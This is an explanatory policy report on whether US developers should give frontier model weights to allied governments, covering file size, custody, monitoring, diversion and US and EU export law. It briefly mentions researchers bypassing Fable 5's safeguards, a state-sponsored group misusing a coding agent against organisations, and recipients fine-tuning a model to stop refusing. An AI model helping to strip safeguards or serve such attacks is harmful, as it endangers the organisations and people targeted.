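# Giving frontier AI model weights to foreign partners to run on their own premises

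## What is handed over when model weights are transferred

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model acquires during training. They are stored in a file, which anyone with suitable software and enough hardware can use to run the model without its maker. Transferring weights means giving that file to another organisation. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, come from American companies. These companies generally keep their weights closed and sell hosted access, in which the customer sends text over a network and the supplier runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer.

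In June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost hosted access to Anthropic's two most advanced Claude models without warning. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to the models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A government that loses access this way has an obvious reason to ask for its own copy of the weights. Most of the supplier's reasons to hesitate follow from what a weights file is and how a model runs from it.

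### From a file to a working system

Inference means running a trained model. For example, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 160,000. Each token becomes a list of numbers that goes through 93 layers. In each layer, the hardware multiplies the list by some of the weights and passes on the result. After the last layer, the model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

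*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of its model of the same name, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them to produce each token, because most of its weights are divided among 896 "experts" per layer, of which it uses 16 at a time. This reduces the arithmetic, but all 2.8 trillion weights still have to be kept in fast memory because the next token may use different experts.

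That memory is in accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the multiplying. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a popular open-source program for serving models, K3 "can barely fit" in one Nvidia DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, and needs at least 16 GPUs if they are B200s. The weights are therefore of little use to a thief with only a laptop, but a ministry with a single server of the right kind can use them to run one of the strongest models in the world.

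It also needs serving software, which loads the weights, splits the work among the chips and handles many users at once. K3's design broke most of the existing programs. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that departs from convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". Moonshot contributed some of the missing code before the release, according to a preview by vLLM (2026). Even on launch day, vLLM could offer only prebuilt packages because the dependencies were too complex for an ordinary installation. Expertise also affects speed. vLLM raised the output for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second by using a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. Volunteers and chip companies do this work in public for an open model, but the supplier of a closed model has the only working code, so a transfer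 has to include that code too, or people who can write a substitute.

Much of what limits misuse of a hosted model is also outside the weights. The refusals that a developer trains into the model are in the weights, but other safeguards, such as input and output filters, account checks and monitoring, are not. When Moonshot ran rival models on 80 of its own coding tasks, it counted ten refusals from a "cyber guard" that OpenAI had placed around GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, British and American government institutes compared K3's hacking ability with that of closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the institutes ran the closed models with such outer safeguards off to measure their full capability. A recipient of the weights alone also starts roughly without these outer safeguards, and has to build or import its own.

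Model weights also need upkeep, because they stay as delivered until somebody replaces them. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, is K3 with further training. It is exactly the same size as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher in *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. A recipient that wants an improvement like this may need a second delivery as large as the first, and staff who can install and test the new weights and keep the drivers compatible.

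### Nineteen minutes

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at 4 bits each, which makes the size of the file easy to estimate:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

Ten billion bits (10 gigabits) per second is an ordinary speed inside a data centre. The actual model is slightly larger than the estimate, partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which takes about 21 minutes to send over the same link. Both transfer times assume that the link runs at full speed and carries no other traffic. A re-uploaded copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* consists of 96 numbered files of about 17 gigabytes each, which together fit on one two-terabyte drive.

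A holder can shrink the file further. *Kimi K3 GGUF* re-encodes the model at under 3 bits per weight, which reduces it to 60 per cent of its original size and the transfer time on the same line to about 12 minutes. Compression this severe normally reduces quality somewhat.

K3 is a stand-in here for closed frontier models, because their developers do not publish the models' sizes. *JFinBench* could compare scores with size only for the nine open-weight models it tested. K3 is a fair stand-in because it ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index in mid-July 2026, behind one Anthropic model and two versions of an OpenAI model, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The exact size matters little, since a closed model five times as large would cross the same link in under two hours. Limits on outbound traffic, one of the protections for a recipient's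 site, work by lengthening that time.

### What custody allows

Custody is practical control of a copy of the weights, including the ability to copy, alter or delete it. A customer using a hosted model has an account that the supplier can meter and close. A recipient with full custody can copy the weights to a hundred machines without this showing up in the supplier's usage records.

The supplier can also no longer see how people use the model. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observes that American developers cannot tell when or how someone abroad uses weights that run locally. OpenAI had told the agency that it and Microsoft found and cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had run those models on their own hardware. NTIA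 noted that the hackers had chosen closed, hosted models anyway. Although hosting does not keep hostile users out, it gives the supplier a chance to notice them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, a few of which the group had managed to breach. Anthropic would have had no activity to monitor if the model had run on someone else's premises.

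A partner that holds a model's weights can also inspect the model. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 case in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model weights and tested them on its own servers for security flaws and built-in censorship. An ally might want an American model's weights to run similar tests, while a rival might want them to study how the supplier builds its models.

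Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost. Suppliers can sell it as a hosted service, in which case they run the job and can refuse it. A recipient that holds the weights chooses the data and the aim, and may train the model to handle its own paperwork better or to stop refusing requests.

Finally, a recipient can keep running the model after the supplier objects. In June 2026, Anthropic's decision cut off everyone's access to the models at once. If an allied ministry had held the weights, Anthropic could not have shut off its copy remotely. It would have had to tell the ministry to stop, and whether the ministry complied would have been a legal and diplomatic matter.

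Where a model runs does not determine who has custody of it. On-premises deployment means only that the hardware is at the recipient's site, and the supplier may still run the system. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google has sold its Gemini models in roughly this way since August 2025. Some sites are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside network connection. An air gap blocks the 19-minute network route, but it also prevents the supplier from monitoring the system remotely, and someone must carry in every update by hand. An employee could still copy the weights onto a two-terabyte drive.

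### Why nobody can prove a return

Model weights are files, so stealing them, unlike stealing a server, can leave nothing missing. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that skilled intruders can copy the weights without altering the original, so the owner never learns of the theft. Access logs and traffic records help detect copying, but only through channels that somebody thought to monitor.

The same property undermines any agreement to return weights. When the agreement ends, the recipient might delete its copy in front of the supplier's engineers. A checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file) can prove that the deleted file was the one the supplier delivered, but no test can prove that it was the only copy. A promise to return or destroy weights therefore rests on trust, unless the hardware never let anyone at the site read the file. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from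 July 2026, proposes dedicated hardware of this kind, which would hold the weights and answer a fixed set of requests, with no operating system to break into. This hardware is still to be built, so a supplier cannot count on it today.

### Dual use and diversion

An item is dual-use when it has both ordinary civilian uses and military or weapons uses. The fullest official statement of how this applies to AI models is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US controls on dual-use exports. It names military and intelligence applications, easier development of weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance as risks, and health care, education and food among the benefits. BIS therefore created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It later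 announced that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. The weights are still dual-use without the rule. Anthropic has reported that one of its models found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The same weights can find flaws for a defender to repair or for an attacker to exploit, so a supplier cannot transfer only the defensive capability.

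Diversion means that the weights, or the use of them, reach a person or purpose that the transfer did not authorise. Regulators mostly apply the word to goods. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS cited the risk of diversion when it began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand on 19 November 2026. The same rule also covers companies in China and other restricted countries that only rent computing power from a foreign data centre. Weights can be diverted in either way, because the file may leave the site, or it may stay there while the wrong people receive accounts on the model. It is also diversion if a health ministry obtains a model for hospital records and lends it to the security service.

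### Who takes part, and what they want

The supplier wants to earn income and establish itself abroad without losing its product. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights inside GPU memory, states that for many providers the trained model is the whole product, and that a competitor who obtains it can serve it at negligible marginal cost.

The supplier's government has two conflicting aims. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule on chips, it spoke of promoting "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from being exploited. Refusing to transfer weights also carries a risk, because an ally that cannot have American weights can download Chinese ones. The Atlantic Council points out that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories, and that China promotes them directly to foreign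 governments.

The attractions for the recipient are continuity and control of its data. The events of June 2026 showed why continuity matters. On data, the Atlantic Council notes that in January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it, which was possible because the records were on OpenAI's servers. A recipient's own courts can still reach records held on its premises. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states cannot keep pace with the leaders in training models but can hope to control inference, and holding another developer's weights is one way to do that.

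Hardware makers profit from every new site, regardless of whose model runs there. In August 2026, NVIDIA published its own re-encoded version of K3, a Chinese model (NVIDIA, 2026). According to the Atlantic Council, it is also working with the software company Palantir to run NVIDIA's own open models for US government agencies. NVIDIA's help with a deployment is valuable, but the company is not a neutral judge of whether the deployment should happen.

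The local operator runs the machines from day to day. It may be the recipient's own technical staff or a data-centre company with other customers. It wants to keep the system running and to be able to log in and repair it at any hour, but that access worries the supplier. The operator can also have its own legal duties. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre must get authorisation from BIS before it starts using covered chips to sell restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

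### The order of the decisions

It makes sense to take the decisions in an order that rules out bad cases early, before much money is spent. Export law comes first, since a transfer that cannot get a licence needs no further study. The partner's need comes next, because the weights can stay with the supplier if assured hosted access would meet that need. If the weights must move, the parties have to settle how much of the model's operation the supplier will keep handling. They then assess what a diverted copy of the particular model would add to the tools adversaries already have, followed by the recipient and the ways a copy could leak. A transfer that passes these checks justifies the expense of securing the site and making safeguards work after the handover. The agreement comes last. It records these decisions and has to say how the arrangement ends, even though nobody can prove that the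 last copy is gone.

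## What permission export law requires

As of December 2026, the US list of controlled exports has no entry for AI model weights. An American company can usually send closed weights to an allied government without a licence, as long as it knows of no forbidden use or user and the Commerce Department has not ordered it to apply for a licence. When the department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

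### What counts as an export

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology. Under them, sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. An in-country transfer is a change in the user or the use within one foreign country, as when a health ministry lends its model to the security service. A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, such as one of the supplier's own engineers.

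BIS gives each item on its control list a classification number, which determines the countries where exporting it requires a licence. Most unlisted products are classed as EAR99 and can go to most destinations without a licence, unless the recipient or the use is forbidden. Published software and technology are generally outside the regulations, so an American developer needs no licence to put open weights on a public website.

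Encryption affects when the exporter needs permission. Under the EAR, sending unclassified software or technology with end-to-end encryption is not an export if the sender meets certain technical standards and does not deliberately store the data in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But handing over the key needs the same permission as handing over the readable file. In principle, a supplier could place encrypted weights at an allied site and withhold the key until its lawyers had completed their review.

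### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule) of January 2025 created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The classification did not cover closed models below that threshold or any open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight that the model uses. A closed model that used 104 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, would therefore have reached the threshold after this much training text:

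10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

The threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with a more efficient method could have trained a more dangerous model while staying below the threshold.

Above the threshold, BIS required a licence for every country and would have applied a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). Allied firms could avoid this through an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, lists the conditions. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed allied country. The recipient itself could not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met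 three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 countries in the favoured tier. Japan was one of them, so a Japanese bank could have run a controlled American model at a branch in Kenya if the storage there was secure enough. Poland and Israel were outside the tier, so a Polish ministry would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed it should refuse.

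The rule also covered weights produced abroad. If a company trained a model above the threshold in a foreign data centre on American-controlled chips, BIS treated the weights as subject to US law. It treated versions fine-tuned or compressed abroad the same way. A recipient that adapted the model on its own premises could have created a new item under American control.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce it in the meantime. The control on weights was still formally law. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies therefore had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. It also reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 for a formal determination on the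 status of Commerce's announcement.

BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The control on weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule on remote access to chips took effect. Morrison Foerster confirms that this rule removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

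The AIA exception no longer exists, but BIS could start from its finished text if it decides to control weights again. A supplier whose foreign sites already meet the 2025 storage conditions would then probably have less to change.

### The June 2026 letters

BIS can also require a licence without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a specified export needs one. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to NVIDIA in 2025 about chips for China. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one addressed to Anthropic, the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

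The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and researchers. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* explains that Fable 5 was a public version of the same underlying model with heavy safeguards. Officials acted after hearing that researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic examined the technique and judged the software flaws it exposed to be minor and already known.

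Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the terms and the legal basis. The licence requirement covered any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, and even access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
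- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown saw difficulties with both. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The provision on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, which the firm called "without precedent". The firm accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, a control on model weights that was still formally in force. Anthropic's customers never received any weights.

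On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did not cover allied governments. Fable 5 stayed under the order.

Lutnick then lifted the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter to Anthropic of 30 June. Reuters saw the letter, and its report in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* states that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the operative sentence, which names both models and includes deemed exports. Some accounts mention only Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had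 restored global access to Fable 5, and Lutnick named only Fable in a public post, which CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes. The letter is better evidence because it changed the legal position. These accounts may omit Mythos 5 because Anthropic had always restricted it, so it did not become generally available afterwards.

In return, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. It could not keep the reporting promise for a copy on an allied ministry's own server unless the ministry reported its own misuse. Before transferring the weights of these models or their successors, Anthropic would need to agree with Commerce on how that promise applied.

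The lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling, so Commerce can use the same legal theory again without a court decision against it. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

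### Why a file is easier to control than a service

The June letter departed from BIS's long-standing view of remote access, which the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company exports software if it sends the code abroad or offers it there for download. BIS had held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

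A hosted frontier model fits this scheme badly because a foreign customer can have it search for flaws in a power company's software without ever receiving a file. Congress has considered but not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. BIS had argued for the bill, and both Mayer Brown and WilmerHale take this as a sign that BIS may lack the power today. In the November 2026 rule, BIS attached its restriction to the chips in the data centre, but WilmerHale still questions whether the statute supports all of it.

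These doubts matter much less for a transfer of weights. Even on BIS's oldest and narrowest reading, sending a file out of the country is an export, so Commerce would not need the new statute to stop it. Commerce would still have to show that weights count as software or technology under the EAR, and perhaps that they help to develop, produce or use a specific item. Even so, a letter forbidding a supplier to send weights to an ally would probably be harder to challenge than the letter of June 2026. For now there is no standing licence requirement in either case.

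### What governs a transfer now

Now that 4E091 is gone, the weights of a general-purpose model most likely fall into EAR99, but the exporter should still check the rest of the control list. One entry covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning code that defeats a computer's protections. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking probably does not meet that description, but a version fine-tuned to produce working attacks might.

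Under Part 744 of the EAR, even an EAR99 item needs a licence for certain uses and users, including those involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in listed countries. An allied intelligence service is not itself a restricted user under the military intelligence rule. The exporter must also have no "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which the EAR define to include awareness that such a use is highly probable. A supplier that avoids asking what the weights are for therefore takes a legal risk. Separate provisions restrict what American citizens and companies may do to support forbidden uses, which matters for engineers who stay on site after delivery.

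BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American items. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended this rule until 9 November 2026, and may prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Exporters should check whether the suspension is still in force before relying on a search for the recipient's name alone, and should trace the ownership of any private company that will run the site.

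**Servers.** On-premises deployment often includes hardware, and export law is much stricter on chips than on weights. Under the November rule, a Singaporean ministry could need a licence for the server but not for the model that runs on it. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exports of such chips to about 45 countries need a licence. The United Arab Emirates is among them, but BIS reviews applications for most transfers there with a presumption of approval, and certain approved recipients need no licence.

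Under the same rule, a data centre can provide Chinese and other restricted companies with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance" without authorisation. BIS calculates this figure from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A ministry with one eight-GPU server is far below the limit, but a commercial data centre that also hosts the ministry's model may not be. The National Law Review notes that exporters should keep records of how such a centre checks its customers. If the centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

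The November rule also gave BIS a new power to send is-informed letters about restricted data centres, but the power that Lutnick used in June is more relevant to weights. Mayer Brown suggests that instead of sending a letter, BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items that the list does not yet cover. Every developer could then at least see which technical thresholds worried the government, whereas competitors learn very little from a letter sent to one company.

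In June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, under which developers can choose to give the government access to certain advanced models before release. HSF Kramer says that the review can take up to 30 days and focuses on cyber capabilities, and that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The firm doubts that the process is voluntary, because Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and received the export order anyway. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A supplier planning a transfer has good reason to tell officials early, but joining the review does not give it an export licence.

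**Models for defence.** The State Department licenses arms exports under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A general-purpose model does not fall under ITAR just because an army uses it to summarise documents. ITAR can apply if the supplier fine-tunes the model on controlled technical data about a missile, or builds a version specially for a weapons system, because the US Munitions List includes software and technical data directly related to the weapons on it. Helping a foreign force to adapt or operate such a system can be a "defense service" that needs its own approval, whether or not ITAR covers the model weights. Since 2024, approved users in Australia and the United Kingdom have had a broad exemption, which does not cover a list of excluded technologies. A supplier that is unsure which rules apply can ask the State Department for a formal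 determination.

### The American AI Exports Program

Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program to help groups of American companies sell complete AI packages abroad. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The companies behind a selected package can get diplomatic support and help with federal loans and guarantees.

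Closed models are eligible because the order calls for "AI models and systems" without distinguishing closed from open ones. It also does not specify whether a model must be hosted or delivered as a file, so a package could include closed weights to run on a partner's premises. But selection does not authorise the export of those weights. The order requires every package to comply with US export controls and end-user policies, and a supplier in the programme must pass the same tests as any other exporter. For example, if its package includes servers for Singapore, the licence requirement for the chips still applies.

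### Rules outside the United States

American reexport rules still apply to the weights after they leave the United States, and the recipient's own export law may apply as well. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 treats electronic transmission to a destination outside the Union as an export, and British law also controls electronic transfers. At the end of 2025, neither the EU nor the UK control lists had an entry for model weights. Both can still require a licence for unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses in embargoed countries. The EU can also require one for unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for repression. A German ministry that wanted to pass American weights to a partner in Africa would have to check with both the American and German authorities.

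China also restricts some exports of AI technology. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation and certain voice and text interfaces to its catalogue of restricted technologies. Moonshot AI still published Kimi K3, but a government that relies on Chinese open weights cannot be sure that Beijing will allow the next version to be released.

A recipient in the EU also has to consider the AI Act. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. A recipient that only runs the model does not take on these duties, but one that modifies it may.

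In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission proposed a test based on computing effort. A modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would be:

10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

Suppliers of closed models may refuse to reveal the original figure. If the recipient cannot estimate it either, the Commission lowers the threshold for a model with systemic risk to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that. A recipient that exceeds the threshold must document its modification and the data used for it. If the model has systemic risk, the recipient also takes on the heavier duties.

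How a model is used can create duties even if no one retrains it. A public authority that uses a general-purpose system to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits can become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, so an authority that uses the same weights for a tax office and an intelligence service needs to document the two uses separately before it can rely on the exemption.

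### Questions for the exporter

An American supplier can work through the following questions in sequence to find where export law may stop a transfer. They are not a substitute for legal advice.

1. **Has the developer published these exact weights?** If so, they are generally outside the EAR. A private fine-tuned version of an open model still needs checking, because that version is not public.
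2. **Did anyone build or adapt the model for a weapon, or train it on controlled defence data?** If so, the supplier should go to the State Department before it shares technical details with the partner.
3. **How does BIS classify each part of the delivery?** The weights, the serving software and the servers may have different classifications. The supplier can ask BIS for a formal ruling on any of them.
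4. **Has the government written to the supplier about this model?** The supplier should look for letters that also cover later versions, and for undertakings that it could not keep once the weights had left its machines.
5. **Who will receive and use the weights?** The check should include the ministry, the site operator, their owners and anyone who will have an account. If something suggests a forbidden use, the supplier has to resolve it or apply for a licence.
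6. **Do the servers need a licence in that country?** If they do, the parties should wait for it before fixing a delivery date for the weights.
7. **Which nationals will handle controlled material?** Engineers from a third country can create a deemed export at the supplier's office or a deemed reexport at the partner's site.
8. **What may the recipient do next under its own law and American law?** Moving the weights to another agency, sending them to a neighbouring country and fine-tuning them can each raise a separate question.
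9. **Is every answer still correct on the day of delivery?** The supplier should check the regulations and its correspondence with Commerce again before it releases the decryption key.

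## Whether the partner needs the weights or assured access would do

A partner that asks for a model's weights may only want a service that nobody can switch off, or a place to run the model where foreigners cannot read the partner's data. The supplier can meet some of these needs without handing over the weights. The partner should have to explain why such an arrangement would not be enough, because once the weights are handed over, nobody can prove that every copy has been returned.

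### What allies asked for in June 2026

The order of June 2026 cut off many people using the models for defence. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that Anthropic had given about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries access to Mythos 5 to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number of organisations at around 50. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

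The European Commission objected to the unequal treatment. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation and said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). Brussels also held talks with the White House about restoring access.

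Five days after the order, at the G7 summit in Évian, French President Emmanuel Macron called it "strictly nationalist". AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) reports that he pleaded with the United States not to keep the best models to itself and wanted the democracies' security agencies to work together. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect their critical infrastructure. Clubic, citing Reuters, reports that several delegations suggested a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies to Lutnick. It adds that the summit ended without an agreement and that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

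Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether British dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not directly address national security. She said that Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without", which would give it something to bargain with.

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The chips there are still American, and the campus is still exposed to American law.

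All of these governments wanted access, or wanted to depend on it less, but none asked for a copy of the weights. The closest request came from the French telecoms company Orange, which said that Europe needed an AI service it could control and that nobody could switch off on a whim, according to Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026). The events of June are good evidence that allies want uninterrupted access, but much weaker evidence that they want to hold the weights themselves.

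### Four reasons for wanting a copy

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for attempts to bring models, computing power and data under national control. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted nearly 130 such government-backed projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from roughly 40 in about 30 countries in 2024. A government can give four main reasons for going further and asking for the weights of closed models.

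Continuity is the most obvious reason to want the weights. The June cut-off of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but nobody could have known that on the first day. A cut-off can also hit a single country or person. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, gives two examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. A ministry with its own copy of a model would still have it after a cut-off, though it would lose the supplier's help.

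Another reason is secrecy. The Atlantic Council cites an argument by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the buyer of a closed model gives up private knowledge as well as money, because it has to reveal that knowledge to make the model useful. There is also a legal risk, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. Customers can encrypt stored data with their own keys, but an ordinary hosted model has to process their text unencrypted. Chavez's strongest remedy is to have a domestically controlled operator run the most sensitive work. This would take the records out of the American provider's control, and the operator would not need to be able to copy the weights.

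Some partners want to use a model on a classified network with no outside connection. The weights then have to be inside that network, because it can't connect to a model hosted elsewhere, though the supplier might still lock them to particular hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States wants something similar for itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires American national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their mission systems. An allied defence ministry can fairly ask why its needs are different.

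The last reason a partner may want the weights is to prevent the vendor from vetoing how it uses the model. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge later ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its directive. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies or finances. He is referring to open weights, and he claims that open models have already reached frontier performance. If he is right, allies have little reason to ask for closed weights.

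The supplier will see its veto as a safeguard, so it should ask which forbidden uses the partner has in mind. If there are none, the veto is only a small drawback for the partner, apart from the risk that the supplier changes its rules later.

### Promises of access

The simplest alternative is a promise not to cut the partner off. A supplier cannot promise to disobey its own government, but it can promise to resist an order. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. But a lawsuit may not restore service in time. The court had not ruled on Legion's June suit by the time Commerce withdrew its order.

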